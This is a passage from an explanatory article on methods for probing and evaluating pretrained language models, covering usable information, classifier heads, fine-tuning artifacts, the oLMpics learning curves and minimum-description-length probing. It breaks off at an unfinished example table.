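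If "BERT encodes syntax" means that its hidden states contain information about syntax, the claim is true but uninformative, because the text itself contains that information too. So does a scheme that gives every sentence its own serial number, and so does a network with random weights, since mathematicians have proved that such networks almost surely give different inputs different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

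Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory BERT can't contain less information than fastText, because the word can be worked out from BERT's hidden state. Yet on part-of-speech tags BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. With limited training data, the probes could not extract from BERT's vectors all the information they could extract from fastText's. On grammatical relations BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues suggested measuring how easily a probe can extract information, but did not propose a way to do it.

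### Counting only the information that a classifier can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) already contained a reply. Suppose an army intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages. By Shannon's definition, the messages hold as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted versions, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But the messages are useless to an army that cannot break the code.

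Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of allowed predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers. They define the remaining uncertainty about Y given X as the lowest expected cost that any predictor in the set can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Strictly it is an infimum, a value that predictors may approach without reaching. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input:

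I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is positive. The two numbers determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear classifier can read the label from the sign of the product, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point for any representation that stores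 a label in a highly nonlinear form.

Usable information is also easier to estimate reliably than mutual information between long vectors and labels. Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on its estimation error, and for simple sets of predictors this bound typically halves when the number of examples quadruples.

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to probing. They concluded that mutual information was the wrong target, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that looking for syntax in hidden states makes little sense. On this view, BERT does useful work if it makes a property easier to predict, just as decryption makes a message easier to read. The choice of probe is then a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. If a linear probe predicts the property well, that supports the hypothesis that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values is enough to recover it.

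They also found a flaw in the usual comparison with embeddings. Researchers subtract the score of a probe on the embeddings from the score of a probe on a deeper layer, which penalises the deeper layer for losing track of the word itself. Conditional probing removes the penalty by giving both probes the embeddings:

score of [embeddings, layer] − score of [embeddings, zeros]

In ELMo, usable information about part of speech fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the first and second contextual layers when measured with the ordinary comparison, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information from context lasted much deeper into the network than the ordinary comparison suggested. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a ceiling to this kind of baseline, based on how well the full input can predict the property, so readers can see how much room a probe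 had to improve.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revise Pimentel's earlier argument. They attribute the paradox to the assumption that the probe knows the true probabilities, which in practice would take unlimited data. They instead measure how much information a learner can extract after a given number of examples. This measure can be negative. With very few examples of grammatical relations, probes on BERT-style hidden states overfitted and did worse than a predictor that used only the label counts. The measure links probing to description length, which also accounts for how hard the task is to learn.

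Usable information resolves the paradox, but it defines "encodes" relative to a set of classifiers. A hidden state encodes part of speech for linear classifiers, or for MLPs of a certain size, and the theory doesn't determine which set to choose. A reasonable argument for linear classifiers is that the model's own attention components and output layer also start by taking weighted sums of the hidden state. If a linear classifier can extract the information, the model plausibly could use it too, but showing that it does requires a causal test.

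### When a simple head on a frozen model is enough

*Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2022) explains, for an idealised kind of text, why a simple classifier on a frozen model can work even though pre-training never involved the task. The classifier, or head, takes the model's output probabilities for a masked token as input, rather than a hidden state.

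Wei and colleagues assume that a hidden Markov model generated the text. At each step, the process is in one of several latent states, which are unrelated to the hidden states of a neural network. It emits a word with probabilities that depend on the latent state, then moves at random to the next state. A table W lists these word probabilities, with one row per word and one column per latent state. They also assume that pre-training was perfect, so the language model outputs the exact probability of every word at the masked position. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of the latent states' probabilities, given the text, is above zero.

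This sketch of the argument leaves out a shift by one position. If p lists the probabilities of the latent states given the text, the model's output is G = Wp for a matrix W. If no column of W is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix W† undoes W, so p = W†G. The label is a linear function of p, and therefore of G, so a linear head can compute it. The theorem also requires that the process can start in any latent state and can reach any state from any other.

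For example, suppose latent state A emits three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and state B emits them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the model outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of A must be 0.8, and a head can compute it from the first word's probability alone as (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5. Now add a state C that emits the words with probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Its probabilities are the average of A's and B's, so the model's output is the same whether the state is certainly C or equally likely to be A or B, and no head can distinguish the two cases.

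Such overlaps are unavoidable when there are more latent states than words, which Wei and colleagues expect in realistic settings. Prompt tuning helps by keeping the model frozen and training the head along with a few extra input vectors placed before the text. A suitable prompt vector in effect rules out the latent states that don't matter to the task. Wei and colleagues proved that, with such a vector, only the columns for the states that do matter need to be independent, subject to a technical condition on which states can follow which.

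They also analysed text generated from a lasting memory, such as a sentence's subject or location, and a changing grammatical state. If the label depends on the memory, a head with attention can pick out the positions that reveal the memory and ignore words like "the". This again needs weaker conditions on W.

In simulations with a vocabulary of 10 symbols and 4 to 30 latent states, prompt tuning always beat a linear head, especially when there were more states than symbols. When the data included a memory, an attention head was close to 100% accurate.

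The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not how many labelled examples it takes to find them, and they don't cover classifiers on middle layers. They also qualify the argument from missing answer words, because a property without its own word may still affect probabilities across the whole vocabulary. A trained head can detect this effect, which a comparison of two chosen words would miss.

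### Classifier probes on current models

Researchers now probe much larger models than BERT. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear and MLP probes at every layer of 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. In English, linear probes identified inflection, such as past tense or plural, with about 0.9 accuracy or more at nearly every layer. Their accuracy on the base word, such as "walk" for "walked", started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined in later layers. In Turkish, base-word accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. MLPs did slightly better on base words, but control tasks suggested that some of this advantage came from memorisation.

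Companies also use probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has deployed them in the public versions of Gemini to detect misuse. Existing probes struggled with inputs much longer than those in training. New designs handled the longer inputs, but the probes also needed more varied training data to work well across a broad range of inputs. For a monitor, working on new inputs matters much more than whether the classifier reads a concept from the hidden states or learns it from the labels.

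The difference matters a great deal for research, and Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Character Information in Language Models*, around it. They trained linear probes on 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. Each task had about 800 examples, and no word appeared in both training and test data. The researchers chose the layer on separate folds of the data. They compared each probe with a floor, the best score of simple predictors given only information such as the word's length and which letters it contained, but not their order.

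Comparing the probes with the floor changed some conclusions. On a task of counting how often a letter occurs in a word, probes beat the floor for only 2 of the 16 models, because longer words tended to have higher counts. After the researchers rebuilt the task to remove this and similar shortcuts, probes beat the floor for 14 models.

They also probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question, and the end of a prompt that asked for the word's last letter. At the word itself, the last-letter probe beat the floor by an average of 31 percentage points, and about 73% of that advantage was already present in the input embeddings. At the end of the prompt, the probe beat the floor by 26 points on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 31 at the word, and by 43 points on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, compared with 34 at the word. Asking the question therefore made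 more information available to a linear probe in the larger model. Across all 16 models, this effect grew with size only in the later layers. Acharya and colleagues do not establish whether those layers work out the letter, combine information from several tokens or put existing information into a simpler form.

The researchers also scored the 26 letters with each model's output layer, after three worked examples in the prompt. The probe was 42 points more accurate than answer scoring in the smallest models and about 1 point more accurate in the largest, where both were nearly perfect. But the probe was trained on hundreds of labelled words, so the researchers don't treat the gap as a measure of information the models encode but don't use in their answers.

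## The case for adding an answer-choice head and fine-tuning it

A probe for parts of speech or last letters chooses from a fixed list of labels, but many questions come with their own candidate answers, often whole sentences. SWAG, a 2018 test, has 113,000 such questions. Each gives the start of a scene, such as "A woman sits at a piano", and four possible continuations, such as "She sets her fingers on the keys". No single word can stand for a continuation, and adding up log-probabilities brings back the problem of comparing answers of different lengths.

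An answer-choice head avoids both problems. Devlin and colleagues used one to fine-tune BERT on SWAG, running the model once for each continuation with the opening sentence in front of it. The head was a single new vector v, with one weight for each number in the hidden state. It turned c_i, the last layer's hidden state at the special marker that begins text i, into one logit, and a softmax over the K candidates gave the probabilities:

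s_i = v · c_i

p = softmax(s₁, …, s_K)

The same v scores every candidate, so there can be any number of candidates, of any length. Training adjusts v and all of BERT's weights to raise the probability of the right candidate. On SWAG, the larger BERT beat the test creators' baseline by 27.1 percentage points and OpenAI's first GPT by 8.3. The method became standard, and Hugging Face's *Multiple choice*, a guide to the company's widely used software library, explains it using BERT and SWAG.

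For each candidate, the head receives only the marker's final hidden state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that this is a poor bottleneck because it lacks useful information found in other tokens and intermediate layers.

### What the model can be brought to do

Supporters of fine-tuning want to know what a model can do once it has learned what the task is. A model may fail a zero-shot test because of an odd prompt, and a frozen model may hold the right information in a form that a simple classifier can't use. Fine-tuning lets the model adapt to the format and rearrange its hidden states.

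Fine-tuning can also reveal differences in pre-training, provided that every model gets the same training examples. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT needed only 64 examples from SWAG to beat the best system built on the older ELMo, which got 59% after training on the full set. On HellaSwag, their harder successor to SWAG, the smaller BERT got 40.5% when fine-tuned and 36.2% when frozen with a recurrent network trained on top. Chance is 25%, so neither did well, but letting the pre-trained layers adapt helped.

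However, a random v gives no meaningful score before training. A tutorial notebook hosted by CoCalc explains that users see a warning when they load a model this way because the software discards the head from pre-training and starts a new one with random weights. The score is usable only after training, and by then it also reflects what the model learned from the training examples. On SWAG, BERT needed more than 16,000 examples to approach human performance.

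### High scores on an argument test without the arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, showed how misleading a fine-tuned score can be. They used a test in which each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. Slightly reworded, one item looks like this:

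- Claim: Google's monopoly does no harm.
- Reason: Nobody has to use Google.
- Correct warrant: Rival search engines do not send their users to Google.
- Wrong warrant: Every rival search engine sends its users to Google.

Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger BERT with an answer-choice head on 1,210 such items, starting from 20 random seeds. The best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Five of the 20 runs failed to learn anything useful, so they reported the median, 71.2%, as the fairer average.

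They doubted that BERT had the knowledge of monopolies and search engines that the task seems to need, and they looked for words that predicted the correct answer. A word's coverage is the share of all items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. A productivity above 50% makes the word a useful cue. The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% (65% in the training items alone). Words like "is", "do" and "are" also helped, as did pairs like "will not".

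Next they removed parts of the argument and trained BERT again. Without the claim and the reason, there is no argument to complete, so a model that relied on the argument should have scored no better than chance.

| What BERT received | Median accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |
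| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Everything, with cues balanced | 50.5% | 53.3% |

The warrants alone were enough for 71%. Niven and Kao noted that adding the reason gained four points and adding the claim gained two, which together make up the remaining six. This breakdown is rough because it compares the best runs, and the medians don't follow the same pattern.

The balanced test in the last row is much better evidence. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, if the claim is that Google's monopoly does harm, the correct warrant is that every rival search engine sends its users to Google. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so any rule based only on the warrants gets exactly half the answers right. BERT's accuracy fell to chance when it was trained on the original items and tested on the balanced ones.

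Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the fine-tuned model, but pre-training may still have supplied something relevant. The fine-tuning items rewarded a shortcut, and BERT learned to use it. Peng and colleagues used the fine-tuned score as an upper bound on a model's knowledge, but it isn't a strict one. The score can be too high because the model learned from the examples, or too low because the examples trained it to ignore something it could have used.

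### Where the skill comes from

SWAG had a similar flaw. A language model had written the wrong continuations, and they differed in style from the real ones. When Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the continuations alone, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. It was still 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each continuation. A BERT trained on SWAG got just 34.6% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues described such models as "rapid surface learners" that pick up the quirks of a particular dataset during fine-tuning.

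But some of these quirks are visible without fine-tuning. *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues, 2020) scored SWAG's continuations with RoBERTa's own output layer, without giving the model the opening sentence or training it on the task. The right continuation scored highest 60.6% of the time, presumably because pre-training on human writing had made the model score such writing higher. Answer scoring can therefore also reward a cue that has nothing to do with common sense.

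*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on Winograd sentences, which come in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" is the suitcase. A model got credit only if it was right about both sentences, so random guessing would get 25%. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned with an answer-choice head on Winogrande, a set of about 40,000 such sentences, got 58.5% of the pairs right.

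The zero-shot test replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and masked the word that differs between the paired sentences, as in "because the trophy is too [MASK]". RoBERTa got 54.9% of single sentences right but only 12.5% of pairs. These figures imply that it chose the same word for both sentences in about 85% of pairs, so it mostly ignored the change of noun.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models had learned much of their apparent common sense during fine-tuning. Another explanation they allowed for is that Winogrande's sentences are unnatural and fine-tuning helps a model get used to them. A RoBERTa trained on the masked format did better than one trained on the original format, so the masked format wasn't inherently harder. The large gap shows that pre-training alone can't account for the fine-tuned score, but it doesn't show how much of that score came from new knowledge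 and how much from adapting to the sentences.

Fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts even when the model keeps its pre-trained output layer. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) studied models that answered by filling in a word. After fine-tuning on a few examples, the models tended to treat two sentences made of the same words as having the same meaning, a mistake they made much less often before fine-tuning. Penalising changes to the pre-trained weights reduced the problem. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) also found that models of this type rely on superficial cues and do poorly on items without them.

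### How a random head can distort the hidden states

Fine-tuning can harm a model even when the training data contain no misleading cues. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that one cause is starting the head with random weights.

Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. Pre-training has already produced the ideal hidden state, h = x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to multiply it by 1. But x₂ is zero in every training example. If the researcher freezes h and trains the head, it learns to multiply by 1, and the answers are right for all inputs, even when x₂ is not zero.

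Suppose the head starts at 0.2 and the researcher fine-tunes everything in small steps. The answers are too low at first, so training raises both the head and the weight on x₁ inside h. It never changes the weight on x₂, because x₂ is always zero in the training data. Training stops when the head is about 0.79 and the weight on x₁ is about 1.26, since their product is 1 and every training answer is correct. But for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model now answers 0.79 instead of 1. If the head had started at 1, there would have been no error to correct, and h would not have changed.

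Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. They then tested the idea on image models, using ten test sets that differed from the training images. In one case, for example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Images like those in training | Different images |
|---|---|---|
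| Linear probe on the frozen model | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning from a random head did better on familiar images and worse on different ones, except on two test sets designed to be very similar to the training images. Stopping training early didn't close the gap, even when the researchers used the test images to choose when to stop. In one dataset, starting from a trained head made the average change in the hidden states almost 20 times smaller.

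These were all image models. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested the smaller RoBERTa on 13 text datasets and also found that the hidden states change less when the head is trained first. They added a second reason for this, which is that training the head alone makes its weights much larger, by a factor of about 26 on one dataset. A small change in the hidden states then has a large effect on the logits, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change the hidden states as much.

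A fine-tuned model can therefore do better on held-out questions like those in its training set while losing something the original model had, which matters to anyone studying pre-training. Training the head first makes this loss less likely, but fine-tuning still changes the hidden states.

### A new head or the pre-trained output layer?

Researchers can also fine-tune a model without a new head. They write the task as text, such as "Based on the previous passage, can u marry a dead person in france?", and train the model to fill in "Yes" or "No" with its existing output layer. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compared the two methods in 1,892 training runs of RoBERTa-large.

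They plotted accuracy against the number of training examples for each method and measured the horizontal distance between the curves. For instance, if the prompt reached 70% with 100 examples and the head needed 400, the prompt would be worth 300 examples at that accuracy. They averaged this distance over the accuracies that both methods reached.

A control experiment replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model might have to fill in "Mary" for "yes". The prompt's wording and the output layer stayed the same, but the answer words no longer meant anything useful.

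| Task | Examples that a prompt saves over a new head | Examples saved with names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| CB (a small set similar to MNLI) | 90 | 12 |
| RTE (another set similar to MNLI) | 282 | −122 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | −424 | −70 |

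The prompt did better on seven of the eight tasks, all but WiC, though on some the advantage was very uncertain. On CB, which has only 250 examples, most of the advantage depended on meaningful answer words. On MNLI almost none of it did, because with more examples the model could learn what the names stood for. The remaining advantage may come from the wording of the prompt as well as from the pre-trained output layer, since the models with a new head were not given that wording.

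Tamborrino and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the head. They turned each item into a full sentence, such as "The man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot", and computed a pseudo-log-likelihood for only the words "The man broke his toe". They did the same with the other explanation, "he got a hole in his sock". The scored words are the same for both candidates, so neither gains from being shorter or using more common words. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large got 74% this way on COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per item, and 80% when the researchers also masked longer stretches.

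After fine-tuning on COPA's 400 examples, this method got 92.4%, about 3 points more than a new head trained on the same full sentences with the same type of loss. Its standard deviation across 20 random starts was 1.35 points, compared with 12.8 for the usual answer-choice head. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the gap between the pre-trained layer and the usual head narrowed with more training data. With 1% of the training set, or about 97 questions, the pre-trained layer got 56.7% and the usual head 40.2%. With the full set, they got 76.4% and 75.4%. A low score from a new head after little training may therefore be due more to the head than to the model.

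More recent results show a similarly small difference after full training. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, tested ModernBERT-Large, a masked model with a newer design and more varied pre-training text than BERT's. Across seven classification tasks, the masked-word layer averaged 84.67% and a classification head 84.39%. Nearly all the difference came from one task, rating film reviews on a five-point scale. The comparison also favoured the masked-word layer, because the model using it had first trained on 20 million examples of other tasks, while the model with the classification head had not. The study is good evidence that a new head is unnecessary, but not that it performs worse.

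Its comparison with RoBERTa-Large is more informative about pre-training. Clavié and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same 20 million examples as ModernBERT, then tested both models through their masked-word layers on tasks left out of that training. ModernBERT averaged 47.8% on four tests and RoBERTa averaged 26.4%. But they describe RoBERTa as almost competitive when both models use classification heads, so fine-tuning a new head can hide a large difference between two models.

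### Training a head to predict what the model knows

A new head is clearly useful for predicting P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, because no word in ordinary text marks whether the model is about to answer correctly. To get training labels, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set. The head took the hidden state at the question's last token as input.

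The head that was trained only on trivia had an AUC of 0.86 on trivia questions. It transferred well to arithmetic (0.93) but less well to writing Python functions (0.69) and school mathematics (0.62). Adding arithmetic, Python and missing-last-word tasks to the training data raised the AUC for school mathematics to 0.75, though the training data still contained no school mathematics problems.

The probabilities themselves transferred poorly. On the missing-last-word task, the trivia-trained head gave low probabilities to almost everything. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, was 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

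The head responded to new information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although fine-tuning had included no such articles.

A head like this might only have learned which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained heads on two models of the same size, A and B, with different pre-training data. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on questions that only B got right. B's average was similarly higher on the questions that only B got right. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes with an AUC of 0.87, and A predicted B's with 0.85. Both models predicted A's successes with an AUC of 0.86. So there is some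 sign of self-knowledge, but most of what the head learned seems to apply to both models.

Researchers still use P(IK), though not always with a trained head. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) has the model answer each question 20 times and estimates P(IK) as the share of correct answers. This avoids the problem of what a head learned from its labels, but it requires the correct answer to every question, while a trained head needs correct answers only for its training questions.

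## The case for measuring how little training a task needs

Zero-shot scores can understate what a model learned in pre-training, and final accuracy after fine-tuning can overstate it, so some researchers measure how much training the model needs. They reason that if a few dozen examples take it from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, those examples are too few to have taught it the whole task, so it must have learned most of it in pre-training.

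Talmor and colleagues designed *oLMpics* around this idea. They assumed that a model with useful hidden states would need only a few examples to get used to a task's wording. They compared the learning curves of five models, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, with those of systems that had no pre-trained language model or received almost no language.

### Eight tasks and two set-ups

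The tasks test kinds of reasoning that Talmor and colleagues expected to be hard to learn from predicting words. These are the results in percent for RoBERTa-large, the strongest model overall, with the example sentences slightly shortened in places:

| Task | Example | Chance | Zero-shot | Best after training | Best baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age comparison | A 21 year old is __ than me if I am 35 | 50 | 98 | 100 | 79 |
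| Object size | An airplane is __ than a house | 50 | 84 | 91 | 74 |
| Negation and antonyms | It was __ hot, it was really cold | 50 | 75 | 91 | 80 |
| Always or never | A chicken __ has horns | 20 | 14 | 55 | 56 |
| Shared category | A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of __ | 33 | 45 | 56 | 47 |
| Oldest of three | Of a 23, a 38 and a 31 year old, the __ is oldest | 33 | 29 | 49 | 48 |
| Two properties at once | What is usually located at hand and used for writing? | 33 | none | 87 | 49 |
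| Two facts in a chain | When did the band where Junior Cony played first form? | 33 | none | 50 | 54 |

In the six tasks with a blank, every candidate answer is a single token. The researchers trained only the pre-trained output layer, restricted to the candidates, and froze the rest of the model. Because this layer starts with useful weights, each learning curve can begin with a zero-shot score. In a stricter variant, they also froze the first part of the output layer, a small MLP, and trained only the final layer, so a model that succeeds needs only a linear adjustment.

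The last two tasks have longer answers, so Talmor and colleagues used a new answer-choice head and trained the whole network with it, which rules out a zero-shot score. When they ran age comparison with both the pre-trained layer and the new head, RoBERTa-large still reached the best accuracy with the fewest examples, but the new head needed more of them. A slow start in the last two tasks may therefore be weak evidence about pre-training.

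Most curves cover training sets of 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, with accuracy averaged over several random seeds. Talmor and colleagues summarised each curve with two numbers. One is the maximum accuracy. The other, WS, is a weighted average that favours small training sets:

WS = 0.23 a₆₂ + 0.20 a₁₂₅ + 0.17 a₂₅₀ + 0.14 a₅₀₀ + 0.11 a₁₀₀₀ + 0.08 a₂₀₀₀ + 0.07 a₄₀₀₀

Here a₆₂ is the accuracy after 62 examples, and so on. The three smallest training sets make up 60% of the score.

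Even a fast rise could come from the MLP, which can learn many rules without help from pre-training. For the tasks with a blank, the baseline therefore trains a similar MLP on vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The 50-number vectors of the first 20 tokens are joined into one list about as long as a hidden state. GloVe vectors also come from a large body of text, so the baseline has some prior knowledge, but it lacks whatever a language model adds by combining words in context.

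Two further controls change the wording of the task. The "no language" control reduces an age comparison to "24 __ 55" and replaces the answers "older" and "younger" with "blah" and "ya". The "perturbed language" control keeps the sentence but swaps key words such as "than" for nonsense words. Talmor and colleagues retrained each model on the altered items. Language sensitivity is the drop in accuracy, averaged with the same weights as WS. If accuracy hardly drops, the model was probably learning a rule from the labels and making little use of what it had learned about the words in pre-training.

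### Comparing ages

For age comparison, the training examples used ages from 43 to 120 and the test used ages from 15 to 38, so no model could succeed by memorising numbers.

| Model | Zero-shot | WS | Maximum | Drop without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| BERT-WWM | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68 | 75 | 91 | 25 |
| BERT-large | 50 | 52 | 57 | 0 |
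| BERT-base | 49 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| GloVe baseline | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 |

BERT-WWM is a version of BERT-large pre-trained to predict whole words instead of pieces. It ends up as accurate as RoBERTa-large, so the two look equal if only their maximum accuracy is compared. But BERT-WWM starts at 70%, and it loses much less accuracy than RoBERTa-large when the language is removed. Talmor and colleagues concluded that it learned part of the task from the examples. BERT-large never gets beyond 57%, well below the baseline, so for this task its frozen hidden state at the blank was a worse starting point than a list of ordinary word vectors.

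RoBERTa-large clearly owes its 98% to pre-training, but it learned a narrower skill there than the score suggests. Talmor and colleagues changed the sentence to compare people by year of birth. With years from the 20th century, RoBERTa-large was right 76% of the time, so it usually matched the larger number to the younger person. When they replaced the years with typical ages, accuracy fell to 12%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was consistently choosing the opposite answer. It seems to have treated numbers such as 25 and 30 as ages even though they were years of birth in the sentence. When they put years of birth into the original sentence about ages, it always answered "older".

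The choice of phrasing may also have helped a little. Talmor and colleagues tried several phrasings for each task and kept the one with the best average zero-shot accuracy across all the models. But that can't explain a gap of 48 points between RoBERTa-large and BERT-large on identical sentences.

### Always or never

In the always/never task, a model chooses how often a statement is true from five options ranging from "never" to "always". Crowdworkers supplied the answers for 1,300 statements, and the researchers trained five models on 1,000 of them. Before training, the models scored between 10% and 22%, near or below the chance level of 20%. Training raised their best scores to between 53% and 57%, far above the 35.5% from always giving the most common answer.

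Nearly all of the improvement could have come from the training examples. The GloVe baseline reached 56%, with a WS of 46 compared with 43 to 46 for the language models, and removing the language lowered the models' scores by only 3 to 8 points. Without these controls, the result would look like hidden knowledge that a little training brought out.

The errors fit this explanation. "Rarely" and "often" were the right answers in about a fifth of cases, but the models predicted them less than 1% of the time. For sentences of the form "A dish with pasta __ contains pork", the answer was always "sometimes", whatever the foods. A classifier can answer many questions correctly by learning the usual answer for each kind of sentence. Pre-training may also help little here, since people seldom write that a rhinoceros has no fur.

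The closing summary of *oLMpics* lists always/never among the tasks RoBERTa-large succeeds at, which contradicts the paper's own results. This looks like a mistake, and the entry should perhaps be age comparison, which the list leaves out.

### A high maximum that settles little

RoBERTa-large also did well on object sizes, getting 84% without training. Most of its mistakes involved either the sun or two objects of similar size. The other four models started near chance and mostly stayed close to the baseline. Talmor and colleagues checked whether the words in each task were simply more common in the winning model's pre-training text, but the correlation was only 0.22.

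The shared-category task shows why beating chance without training isn't enough either. All the models did so, scoring 45% to 53%, but none got past 59% after training. For a crow and a horse, a typical wrong answer was "bird". When a wrong option was more closely related to one of the two things than the right answer was, the models chose it 80% of the time. They beat chance before training by matching options to one of the two things, mostly without using the other.

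The result on objects with two properties, such as being at hand and being used for writing, is the hardest to interpret. RoBERTa-large reached 87% after training, against 49% for the baseline, an older neural network designed for pairs of texts. Talmor and colleagues took the high maximum as a sign that the model had the necessary facts. But its WS was only 49, so most of the improvement came late. The new head may have needed many examples before its answers reflected those facts, or fine-tuning may have taught the network the task. The language controls don't show which explanation is right, because accuracy fell by just 2 points with key words replaced and 4 points with almost no language.

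Low sensitivity is weak evidence in this task, though. A person who saw only "hand", "writing" and the options "pen", "spoon" and "computer" would also choose the pen. Talmor and colleagues made a more revealing version by replacing "and" with "but not", so that the right answer had only the first property. The models scored between 79% and 96%, and language sensitivity was again low. Without the words "but not", the question doesn't indicate which object to choose, so the models must have been able to learn that rule from the labels. They may still have relied on pre-training for information about which objects are found at hand.

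Running the same task with a frozen model and with full fine-tuning would help. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does this for semantic roles (who did what to whom). It places the frozen model on a scale where 0 is the score of a randomly initialised model and 1 is the score after full fine-tuning. The frozen model isn't entirely frozen, however. The researchers let its input embeddings train because the input format used a separator in a role that was new to the model, so they added probes on the original hidden states as a check.

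### Counting bits instead of examples

WS depends on weights that Talmor and colleagues chose by hand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) derives a measure of effort from data compression instead. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states of a set of words, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, few bits are enough.

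If a probe gives the right label probability p, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so a full count must also include the bits needed to convey it. Voita and Titov used two methods to account for these.

The **online code** never transmits the probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, using the same procedure and random seed, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, … t_S, the total is:

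L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and i runs from 1 to S − 1. In Voita and Titov's experiments the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time.

Take 16 labels, each "larger" or "smaller", and two models whose hidden states give the following invented results:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Model A: probability of right label | Bits | Model B: probability of right label | Bits |
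|---|---|---|---|---|---|
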